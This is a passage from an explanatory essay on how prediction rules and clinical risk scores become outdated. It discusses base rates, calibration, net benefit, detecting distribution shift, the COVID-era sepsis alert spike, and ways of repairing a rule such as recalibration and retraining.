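Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that base rates and the severity of each mistake affect the best decision only through a single ratio. The barracks from the first section has one woman for every nine men. If both mistakes are equally bad there, the best decisions are the same as they would be in the original town if mistaking a man for a woman were nine times as bad as the reverse. A person who doesn't notice a base-rate shift therefore behaves like someone who has noticed it but gives the two mistakes different relative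 weights.

### A stranger's hair and a car at the kerb

In the invented town, a long-haired person was originally a woman with probability 95% and a short-haired person with probability 5%. After the change of fashion, the figures are 75% and 33%. Here are four uses of the hair rule, with invented costs:

| Use | False alarm : miss | Threshold | Who gets it originally | Who gets it after the change |
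|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet for a women's choir | 1 : 1 | 50% | Long-haired people | Long-haired people |
| The same leaflet when the choir badly needs singers | 1 : 4 | 20% | Long-haired people | Everyone |
| Greeting a stranger as "madam" instead of "excuse me" | 9 : 1 | 90% | Long-haired people | No one |
| Warning about a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy | 1 : 99 | 1% | Everyone | Everyone |

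The ordinary leaflet still goes to the same kind of people, though more copies are wasted. The warning is also unaffected, because hair length was never a good enough reason to withhold it. For the other two uses, the rule is now useless because hair length no longer changes what anyone should do. A cue is useful only when the threshold for acting falls between the probabilities it leads to. For hair length, that range has shrunk from 5–95% to 33–75%.

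None of these mistakes matters much, apart from a missed warning. A pedestrian at a kerb faces very different consequences and can also check. Suppose that looking one way is enough at 99 crossings out of 100, and that at the remaining one there is a 1% chance of being hit and killed by a car from the other side. The risk of death from not looking both ways is then 1 in 10,000 per crossing. For a pedestrian with 40 years (about 1.26 billion seconds) left to live, the expected loss is about 126,000 seconds, or 35 hours, compared with the one second a second look takes.

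Looking only one way is worthwhile only if the rule fails less than once in about 12.6 million crossings. The exact value placed on a life hardly matters, because even at a thousandth of that value, looking both ways would be worth 126 times what it costs. Churchill's hurry in New York was therefore not worth the risk.

Checking is better than relying on a rule when the trouble of checking is less than the trouble a mistake would cause multiplied by the chance of making one, assuming the check always gives the right answer. The choir's volunteer could ask strangers whether they are women, but the embarrassment would probably be worse than wasting a few leaflets.

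### A score that doubles every risk

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are right. Suppose that a doctor treats patients whose risk of an illness is above 10%, and that an old risk score now states exactly twice the true risk:

| Patients | True risk | Stated risk | Will fall ill | Will stay well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 2% | 5 | 495 |
| 400 | 5.5% | 11% | 22 | 378 |
| 100 | 19% | 38% | 19 | 81 |

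Doubling every risk leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC is 0.77 for both the stated and the true risks. But the doctor now treats 500 patients instead of 100, because she is in effect treating everyone whose true risk is above 5%. A 5% threshold would suit someone willing to give 19 unnecessary treatments for every necessary one, whereas her own threshold of 10% implies that she would give only nine.

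Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, devised a way of measuring the damage. They assume that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs false alarms against misses, so nobody has to estimate the costs separately. The measure is called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients

True positives are the patients who get treatment and need it, and false positives are those who get it unnecessarily. The weight w is the threshold divided by one minus the threshold, which at 10% is 1/9. For the 1,000 patients above, leaving out the final division, the results are:

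| Who gets treatment | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 46 | 954 | −60 |
| Stated risk above 10% | 41 | 459 | −10 |
| True risk above 10% | 19 | 81 | 10 |

A net benefit of 10 is as good as treating ten patients who need treatment and no one who doesn't. The score achieves this when its probabilities are correct, but if they are doubled, the doctor would do better to ignore the score and treat no one.

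The same faulty score would not change the decisions of a doctor with a threshold of 5%, because each of the three groups is on the same side of 5% whether she uses the true risks or the stated ones. Vickers and Elkin therefore recommend calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds and plotting it as a decision curve, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. If the doctor with the 10% threshold knew that the score doubled the risks, she could also use it safely by raising her cut-off to 20%.

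### Worse than having no score

In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) studied when a miscalibrated score does worse than treating everyone or treating no one. They simulated large populations, gave each a perfectly calibrated score, and then distorted its probabilities without changing the ranking. Every kind of distortion lowered net benefit, but only some made the score worse than using no score.

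If a score overstates every risk, the patients it places below the threshold really are below it, and leaving them untreated is correct. Using the score therefore can't be worse than treating everyone. It can be worse than treating no one, though, because it places some patients above the threshold who belong below it. Treating no one is the better of these two simple policies when the threshold is higher than the overall rate of illness, so that is when overstating risks can do harm. In the example, the threshold is 10% and the rate is 4.6%. By the reverse argument, a score that understates every risk can do harm when the threshold is below the overall rate.

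A score with a calibration slope below 1 makes predictions that are too extreme, so it can do harm at thresholds either above or below the overall rate. This is worrying for the hospital systems whose slopes had fallen to about 0.7 after a year or two of use. A slope above 1 lowered net benefit in the simulations but never made a score harmful. Miscalibration did less damage when discrimination was better and when the threshold was close to the overall rate.

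Van Calster and Vickers found the same problem in patients who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes from these patients afterwards, but the operation brings no benefit if the nodes contain only benign tissue. A model built on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, estimated the chance that the tissue was benign. Among 315 patients in Indiana, only 27% did. The model's AUC fell from 0.85 in Norway to 0.77 in Indiana, where its slope was 0.53.

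Doctors with thresholds between 65% and 90% would have done better to operate on everyone than to use the model. Such thresholds are plausible, since few doctors would skip the operation without being fairly sure that there was no cancer. Correcting the model's probabilities removed this disadvantage, though Van Calster and Vickers tested the correction on the same patients they had used to make it.

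In a test of a version of the Framingham score in British general practice, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. The score overstated risk, and using it was worse than treating no one when the threshold for treatment was a predicted risk of about 20% or higher.

The model that ranks patients better isn't always the one to use, either. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for the PCPT model, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. About 41% of the men had cancer. According to Van Calster and Vickers, the Sunnybrook model understated risk and did harm at some thresholds below 41%, while the PCPT model overstated risk and did harm at some thresholds above it. A doctor who would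 do up to five biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 20%, which is on the side where the Sunnybrook model can be harmful.

*A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) concludes that a score can't be harmful in this sense if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match the observed frequencies. Even a score that barely separates patients by risk is then safe to use, although it may not be worth collecting the data for. Yet calibration still gets too little attention, according to *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019).

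### Weaker, uninformative or reversed

A stale rule can be in one of three states. It may still point the right way but less reliably, it may have stopped carrying any information, or it may point the wrong way. Here is what each would look like in the invented town, with 500 women and 500 men:

| State of the hair rule | Women with long hair | Men with long hair | Chance that a long-haired person is a woman | Right with the old rule | Right with the opposite rule |
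|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker but useful | 60% | 20% | 75% | 700 | 300 |
| Uninformative | 40% | 40% | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Reversed | 20% | 60% | 25% | 300 | 700 |

A rule that has weakened is worth keeping for decisions it can still change, as long as its user becomes less confident in it. A rule that has become uninformative should be dropped in favor of the base rate or another cue. A rule that has reversed does the most harm if nobody notices, but it is as informative as a weakened rule to someone who knows about the reversal.

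Counting hair lengths can't show which state the rule is in, because 400 people have long hair in all three versions of the town. But a user who is unsure can still decide by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the rule has either weakened or reversed, and the probability that it has reversed is r. A long-haired person is then a woman with probability 0.75 − 0.5r. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the old rule is worth following as long as r is below a half. If the user needs to be more than 60% sure that the person is a woman, r has to be below 30%. If the user needs to be more than 90% sure, the rule is no use even if r is zero.

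A rule can also remain useful for one comparison after it has become misleading for another. For the mayflies in the invented valley, strong polarisation was still a useful sign of water rather than grass, but asphalt polarised light more strongly than water did.

### Are dolphins fish?

People once counted dolphins and whales as fish, and most educated people now call this a mistake. The animals haven't changed, so this case looks different from a rule that fails because fashions or hospitals have changed. It raises the question of whether an outdated category can be false or only less useful.

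Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in Slate Star Codex's *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014) that categories can be more or less useful but not true or false. He imagines telling King Solomon that whales are not *dag*, the Hebrew word for fish. Solomon replies that *dag* means finned creatures that swim in the sea. He only wants to know whether to put whale oil under his Ministry of Dag, which has ships, or his Ministry of Behemah, which has hunters on horseback. Whales do have tiny hairs, but Alexander thinks no fact makes Solomon's use of the word wrong. He compares categories to national borders, which can also serve their purpose well or badly. He says a category of "fish" made up of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid but not false.

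Zack Davis replies in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) that the comparison with borders fails because people use categories to make predictions. Someone who hears that an animal is a dolphin can predict, without seeing it, that it has fins and a tail. Nobody uses the borders of the United States to predict a place's longitude from its latitude. A person's purposes determine what is worth predicting, but which grouping predicts it best then depends on the facts.

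He illustrates this with a number drawn at random from 1 to 8. With no other information, the best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is at most 4 or at least 5 rules out half the possibilities and reduces the error to 1.25. Learning whether it is odd or even also rules out half, but reduces the error only to 5. Grouping by size is therefore much better for estimating the number, while grouping by odd or even is perfect for determining whether that number of people can be split into pairs. The better grouping depends on the purpose, but nobody can choose which grouping works for a given purpose.

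Dolphins can be treated in the same way. These predictions use the typical features of fish and mammals that Alexander lists:

| Question about a dolphin | Prediction from "fish" | Prediction from "mammal" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it live? | In water | On land | In water |
| What does it have for limbs? | Fins | Legs | Fins |
| How does it breathe? | Gills | Lungs | Lungs |
| How does it reproduce? | Lays eggs | Gives birth | Gives birth |

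Solomon needs the first two answers, so calling a dolphin a "fish" works for him. It would mislead an aquarium keeper, because a dolphin drowns if held under water. Davis accepts that dolphins belong with fish for some purposes and with mammals for others, and sees no contradiction in that.

The two writers agree more than they seem to. Alexander later added a note to the Slate Star Codex post saying that the world usually suggests only a few plausible definitions, and that the penalties grow the further people depart from them. They still disagree about whether reasons unrelated to prediction, such as kindness, can justify moving a boundary. Alexander wrote the post to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, arguing that this can relieve great distress. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context for My Philosophy of Language Agenda*, Davis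 says that such classifications must be defended on their empirical merits and can't be made true by definition.

Davis also claims that moving a boundary for such reasons works like lying about some of the cases. One reader objected that nobody is deceived if the speaker is open about the new definition. That seems right for listeners who know about it, but others will keep making the old predictions from the word, and their rule will have gone stale although only the language has changed. Davis concedes that philosophical argument can't establish which definition is right, only that one that fits the facts less well leads to worse predictions. Whether those worse predictions are worth accepting depends on what people gain in return, as with any other mistake.

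Ancestry alone doesn't determine whether dolphins are fish either. A trout is more closely related to a dolphin than to a shark, so any complete branch of the family tree that contains both trout and sharks must also contain dolphins, and people. This undercuts Alexander's assumption that modern biologists define "fish" by genetics alone. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* recounts how Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this family-tree argument to defend calling dolphins fish. The ordinary category includes sharks but not dolphins, so it depends on body and way of life as well as descent.

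The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* takes a third position, that whales used to be fish and no longer are, because educated people now use the word "fish" differently. This is a plausible account of the word, but anyone who inferred from the old category that whales breathe through gills was wrong even then.

The hair rule also combines a grouping, long-haired and short-haired people, with a claim about the town. The grouping can't be false, though it can stop being useful. The claim that a long-haired person there is 95% likely to be a woman became false when the fashion changed. Discrimination measures how useful the grouping still is, and calibration measures whether the claims about it are true. The doctor's score that doubles every risk still groups patients usefully, but the percentage it gives each of them is wrong.

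## Noticing that a rule is out of date, and repairing it

Once the doctor knew that her risk score doubled every risk, she could halve its results and keep using it. Noticing such an error is often harder than correcting it, because an outdated rule produces classifications as readily as a good one.

### Two towns with the same streets

In two hypothetical towns, the streets, kerbs and crossings are identical, but people drive on the left in one and on the right in the other. A visitor who has only photographs of the empty streets can't tell which town is which, however many photographs there are. Seeing one passing car would almost settle it. If X is how the street looks and Y is the side people drive on, P(X) is the same in both towns but P(Y|X) is reversed, and photographs of empty streets show only X.

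*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that working out a classifier's accuracy in a new environment from unlabeled inputs requires an assumption about the shift strong enough to determine the new P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the input. This holds even for someone who knows everything about the environment in which the classifier formed, including the true classes, and how often each kind of input occurs in the new one. So nobody can detect a concept shift from inputs alone if it leaves the mix of inputs unchanged.

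Base-rate shift and covariate shift are two such assumptions, and they can give different answers from the same data. After the change of fashion in the invented town, 60% of women and 20% of men had long hair. Suppose 240 of the 1,000 people in a neighbouring village have long hair. Under base-rate shift, each sex is as likely to have long hair as in the town, so the village has 100 women and the rule classifies 780 people correctly. Under covariate shift, a person with a given hair length is as likely to be a woman as in the town, so the rule classifies about 687 correctly.

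Garg and colleagues have a similar example with two bell curves, and say that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the assumptions can agree if the classes were equally common at first and the rule makes both kinds of mistake equally often. For the original hair rule at the barracks gate, both give an accuracy of 95%. But their agreement would not rule out a third possibility, that soldiers wear their hair differently.

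Many real concept shifts leave some trace in the inputs. The change of fashion reduced the share of townspeople with long hair from 50% to 40%. Anyone counting them would have noticed the drop, but couldn't have learned its cause from the count.

### Tests on the inputs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested ways to automate this kind of count for images. Each method reduced every image to a few numbers, then compared old and new images with a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference would be if both sets came from the same source. Using the classifier's own output as those numbers worked best overall. For example, if a network that classifies handwritten digits starts labeling far fewer images as zeros, its inputs have probably changed.

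They altered images from two standard collections, one of digits and one of small colour photographs. The table shows how often the best method noticed, depending on how many new images it had:

| Change to the images | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all changes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large rotations, shifts and zooms | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Fewer images of one class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
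| Faint noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The third row is a base-rate shift, and the method missed it more often than not even with 1,000 images.

The tests also flagged harmless changes. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other, the alarm went off, but the classifier worked as well as before. Even the official division of the digits into training and test images set off the alarm, apparently because the sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right. An alarm alone therefore doesn't show that a rule is failing, but it is a reason to check.

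Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the new images that look least like the old ones with their true classes. They got a good idea of the classifier's accuracy by labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Since the strangest images are often the hardest to classify, this method probably underestimates the classifier's accuracy.

Counting missing and late inputs is a simpler check that can also help. These were associated with poor calibration in the four hospital systems Kopanitsa studied, and a hospital can count them every day without waiting for patient outcomes.

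### A model's own confidence

Most classifiers give a probability with each prediction, but it may not drop enough to show that the cases have become unfamiliar. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on rotated digits and on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell more than confidence did.

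Temperature scaling, a popular correction, makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, which developers choose using held-back cases. It gave well-calibrated probabilities on undistorted images and much worse ones on heavily distorted images. On images that weren't digits, most of the networks trained to recognize digits still gave some digit a high probability.

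Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked best on the distorted photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On strongly distorted digits, a different method did better. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help. Even the averaged networks became less well calibrated as distortion increased. The networks in these tests are small by current standards, so the exact results may not carry over. But the problem has persisted, and calibration slopes fell in Kopanitsa's 2026 study too.

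Garg and colleagues use confidence less directly. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of held-back cases from its original environment. Their method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 75% of new cases exceed it, the method predicts an accuracy of 75%. Across a range of image and text collections, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also prove that it must fail on some shifts. For example, a classifier that predicted the direction of traffic from photographs of empty streets would be equally confident in both of the invented towns. The method would therefore predict the same accuracy for both, although the true accuracies are 100% and 0%.

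### Checking the true answers

Checking a rule against a few true answers can reveal more than examining thousands of inputs. Suppose someone in the invented town asks 20 random people their sex and raises the alarm if the hair rule was wrong about four or more. If the rule is still 95% accurate, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.6%. If its accuracy has fallen to 70%, the chance of detecting the drop is about 89%. In the barracks, this check would usually raise no alarm because overall accuracy is still 95%. Asking 20 long-haired people would work better there, since about six of them would be men, compared with one in the original town.

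The outcomes needed to check a rule often arrive late. A ten-year forecast of heart disease takes ten years to test fully. Even when outcomes are known quickly, the repair can be slow. Hospitals soon learn which heart patients have died, but the original EuroSCORE, which already overstated risk in 2001, had no successor until 2012.

It would help to know how long a rule is likely to last. Iovine and colleagues propose a measure called the stability horizon, the time for which a model keeps at least a chosen share of the accuracy that a freshly trained one would have. In their test, a network that identifies land use in satellite images kept at least 60% of a fresh model's accuracy for about five years, on average, after its last update. That standard is lenient, because if a fresh model were right 60% of the time, an old one would meet it by being right 36% of the time.

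They also report that drift took an average of 6.4 years to become statistically evident. But for eight of the ten starting years, it never became evident in the six years they could observe, and they counted each of those as 7 years, so the average mostly reflects that choice. Both measures need the true classes from later years, as does a drift matrix like the one for the yearbooks. These measures therefore show how earlier models aged, but not directly whether the model in use is going out of date.

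### How people respond to signs of change

People without a statistical test also have to decide whether a surprise is a fluke or a sign that things have changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this with simulated draws from urns. The computer started with an urn of mostly red balls and, before each draw, might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the mixture in each urn and the chance of a switch. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago completed 18 rounds with varying settings. After each of the ten draws in a round, they gave the probability that the switch had happened.

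The correct answer depends heavily on the settings. Suppose that the first ball is blue. If the urns are 60% red and 60% blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%, the odds that it has happened are

(2/98) × (60/40) ≈ 0.03

which is a probability of about 3%. If the urns are 90% red and 90% blue and the chance of a switch is 20%, the odds are

(20/80) × (90/10) = 2.25

or about 69%. The participants' answers varied much less between settings than they should have. When switches were likely and the urns very different, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by only 12. When switches were rare and the urns similar, it should have raised them by about 6 points and raised them by 2.

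Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal they see and too little to the process that produced it. They predicted relatively more overreaction where change is rare and evidence is weak, and more underreaction where change is common and evidence is strong. Participants in the first experiment underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, but the degree of underreaction mostly varied as predicted.

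Random errors could produce a similar pattern, since a participant who should say 99% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 people, using sequences whose correct final answer was always around 40%, 50% or 60%. The same pattern appeared, this time with clear overreaction as well as underreaction.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for an ideal observer, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Where switches were rarest and the urns most similar, the true chance that the switch had happened averaged only 11% when students first predicted blue. Where switches were most frequent and the urns least similar, it averaged 90%.

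The 90% looks worse than it is, because in that setting the first blue ball raises the correct probability from just over 20% to more than 75%, so even an ideal observer could never switch at 50%. At the other extreme, some of the early predictions of blue may have been guesses, since 40% of the balls from the first urn were also blue.

If people treat rules as they treated the urns, they may abandon a good rule after a few striking exceptions where exceptions are common and change is rare, and may be slow to give up a bad one where changes are frequent and obvious. For example, a driver who crosses between left-hand and right-hand countries every week should react to the first car on the unexpected side. Practice may not help much, because participants in the first experiment improved early but still showed system neglect at the end. They also had the advantage of knowing exactly how likely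 a change was, which few people know outside a laboratory.

### A sepsis alarm in the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan noticed that the Epic Sepsis Model was raising too many alarms. This computer program warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The university paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

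Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Two weeks after | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,861 | 6,634 |
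| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,042 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 15% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that alone can't explain the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a rate of only 14%. Total alerts rose by 43%, which means that many came from patients who were sicker than those before, or who had the new disease.

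Wong and colleagues didn't measure the program's accuracy, so the count doesn't show that the alerts were wrong. They note that more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so an accurate program might also have raised more alerts. But even correct alerts can do harm if staff can't respond to them all, and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which may need different treatment from COVID-19. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, as saying that even well-resourced hospitals can act on only a limited number of alerts.

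Counting alerts requires no outcome data and almost no mathematics. In this case, managers could have seen from the count that something had changed about a week before the alerts reached their new level, but they would still have had to look at patients to decide whether to trust the alerts.

### Repairs and the assumptions behind them

Each repair works only if something about the old rule, or about recent cases, still holds:

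| Repair | What it takes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for a new base rate | The new base rate | Each class looks as it did |
| Recalibrate | Some recent cases with known classes | The rule still ranks cases well |
| Retrain | Many recent cases with known classes | Coming cases will resemble recent ones |
| Abstain | Another way to decide | The user can tell which cases the rule can't handle |

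Correcting for a new base rate is the easiest repair. In the original town, the odds that a long-haired person is a woman are 19 to 1. The odds that a random person is a woman are 1 to 1 in the town but 1 to 9 in the barracks, so the odds for a long-haired person must be divided by 9. This gives 19 to 9, or about 68%, which matches the direct count. For a short-haired person, the odds of being a woman are 1 to 19 in the town and 1 to 171 in the barracks, where the probability is about 0.6%.

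The user can find the new base rate without asking anyone's sex. If w is the share of women and 14% of the people in the barracks have long hair, then 0.95w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.14, so w is 10%. Garg and colleagues cite techniques of this kind going back to 2002.

The same calculation gives badly wrong answers when it is applied to the wrong kind of shift. After the fashion changed in the town, women still made up half the population, and 40% of the population had long hair. The equation would put the share of women at 39%, and the corrected chance that a short-haired person is a woman would be 3%. The true chance is 33%, so the uncorrected rule's figure of 5% was slightly closer.

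Recalibration would work in the town, because someone who checked enough people there would learn the right probabilities. But the rule wouldn't classify more people correctly, because recalibration adds no information to the cue. With a score like EuroSCORE, the user might adjust only the intercept, which requires fewer cases, or the slope as well. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can change the probabilities in any way that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two cases.

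Retraining can improve the ranking too, but it takes more data and work. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared policies for maintaining a credit-risk model, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. One policy retrained the model every year on the previous three years of data. Others acted selectively, for instance by recalibrating when the inputs had changed moderately and calibration had worsened, and retraining when the inputs had changed severely. The selective policy they preferred performed more steadily than yearly retraining and cost about 73% less, but it ranked loans by risk somewhat less well.

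The saving depends on the researchers' assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. They also chose the policy after trying 23 on the same nine years of loans, so a lender who had to choose in advance would probably do less well. Steadiness is also an odd goal on its own, because their measure penalizes improvements as well as declines, and a model that was equally bad every year would get a perfect score. Still, the results support repairing a rule when there is evidence that it needs repair, rather than on a fixed schedule. For that evidence, the lender needs to know which loans went bad, which can take years.

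Abstaining means leaving a case to another rule or to a person. A program could abstain whenever its confidence is low, but this safeguard is weakest on unfamiliar cases, where it is most needed. Ovadia and colleagues found that models made confident predictions about images unlike anything in their training data. Michigan's hospital abstained more crudely by turning off every alert, including any that were right.

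### The year Leslie was born

A rule based on first names can go out of date much as one based on hair can. Blevins notes in *Algorithmic Gender Inference* that "Leslie" was mostly a man's name in the United States early in the 20th century and mostly a woman's by the end of it. Misa (2022), in *Temporal Analysis and Gender Bias in Computing*, calls this the "Leslie problem". He found 300 affected names in US Social Security records from 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. He warns that popular software for guessing sex from names can mislead historians.

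In *Jane, John … Leslie?*, Blevins and Mullen (2015) keep the rule up to date by looking up how often a name belonged to each sex in the time or place under study. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the Leslies born in 1900 were boys, that 95% of those born in 2000 were girls, and that the two groups are the same size. A rule that ignores birth year gives every Leslie a 52.5% chance of being female, so its best guess is right only 52.5% of the time. A rule that uses birth year gives a 10% chance for those born in 1900 and 95% for those born in 2000, and classifies 92.5% of all the Leslies correctly.

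Adding a date doesn't fix most rules, but it works for names because parents name a child decades before a historian comes across that person as the author of an article, so the relevant records already exist when someone needs them. The same isn't true of hair, which people can change at any age.

The historian still has to know roughly when the person was born. Someone who published an article in 1950 might have been born in 1885 or 1925. *Predicting Gender Using Historical Data*, a guide on CRAN, the main archive of add-ons for the R programming language, says the software that implements the method can average over a range of birth years and lets the user choose the country. For names whose gender balance changed quickly, a wide range brings back much of the uncertainty. As with "delve", the estimates are more reliable for a large group than for one person, because some of the Leslies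 born in 1900 were girls.

### When a useful warning spoils the record

Recalibration and retraining both depend on recent outcomes, but a useful warning can change those outcomes, as when the nurses in the earlier example prevented collapses. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

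Suppose that 1,000 patients a year have a certain warning sign, and 200 of them would collapse without extra care. Extra care prevents half of these collapses, and a hospital gives it to anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. In the first year, the model correctly predicts 20%, the patients get extra care, and 100 collapse. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, which show a risk of only 10%. In the second year, nobody with the sign gets extra care, and 200 collapse. The next retraining restores the warning, and the cycle starts again:

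| Year | Predicted risk | Extra care | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 200 |

Each retrained model accurately describes the year of data it was trained on. The hospital would have done better to keep the original model, even though half as many patients collapsed in the first year as it had predicted.

Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model and continuing to monitor its performance. In this example, the model would estimate a risk of 20% without extra care and 10% with it, and the hospital would base its decision on the first figure. To keep that figure up to date, the hospital needs data on recent patients who had the warning sign but didn't get extra care. A successful warning system leaves few such patients, and they may differ from the rest, for instance because the nurses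 judged them to be in no danger. The hospital could withhold the warning for a small random group, but some of those patients would then go without care that it believes they need. Using records from before the hospital introduced the system avoids that problem, but those records go out of date too.
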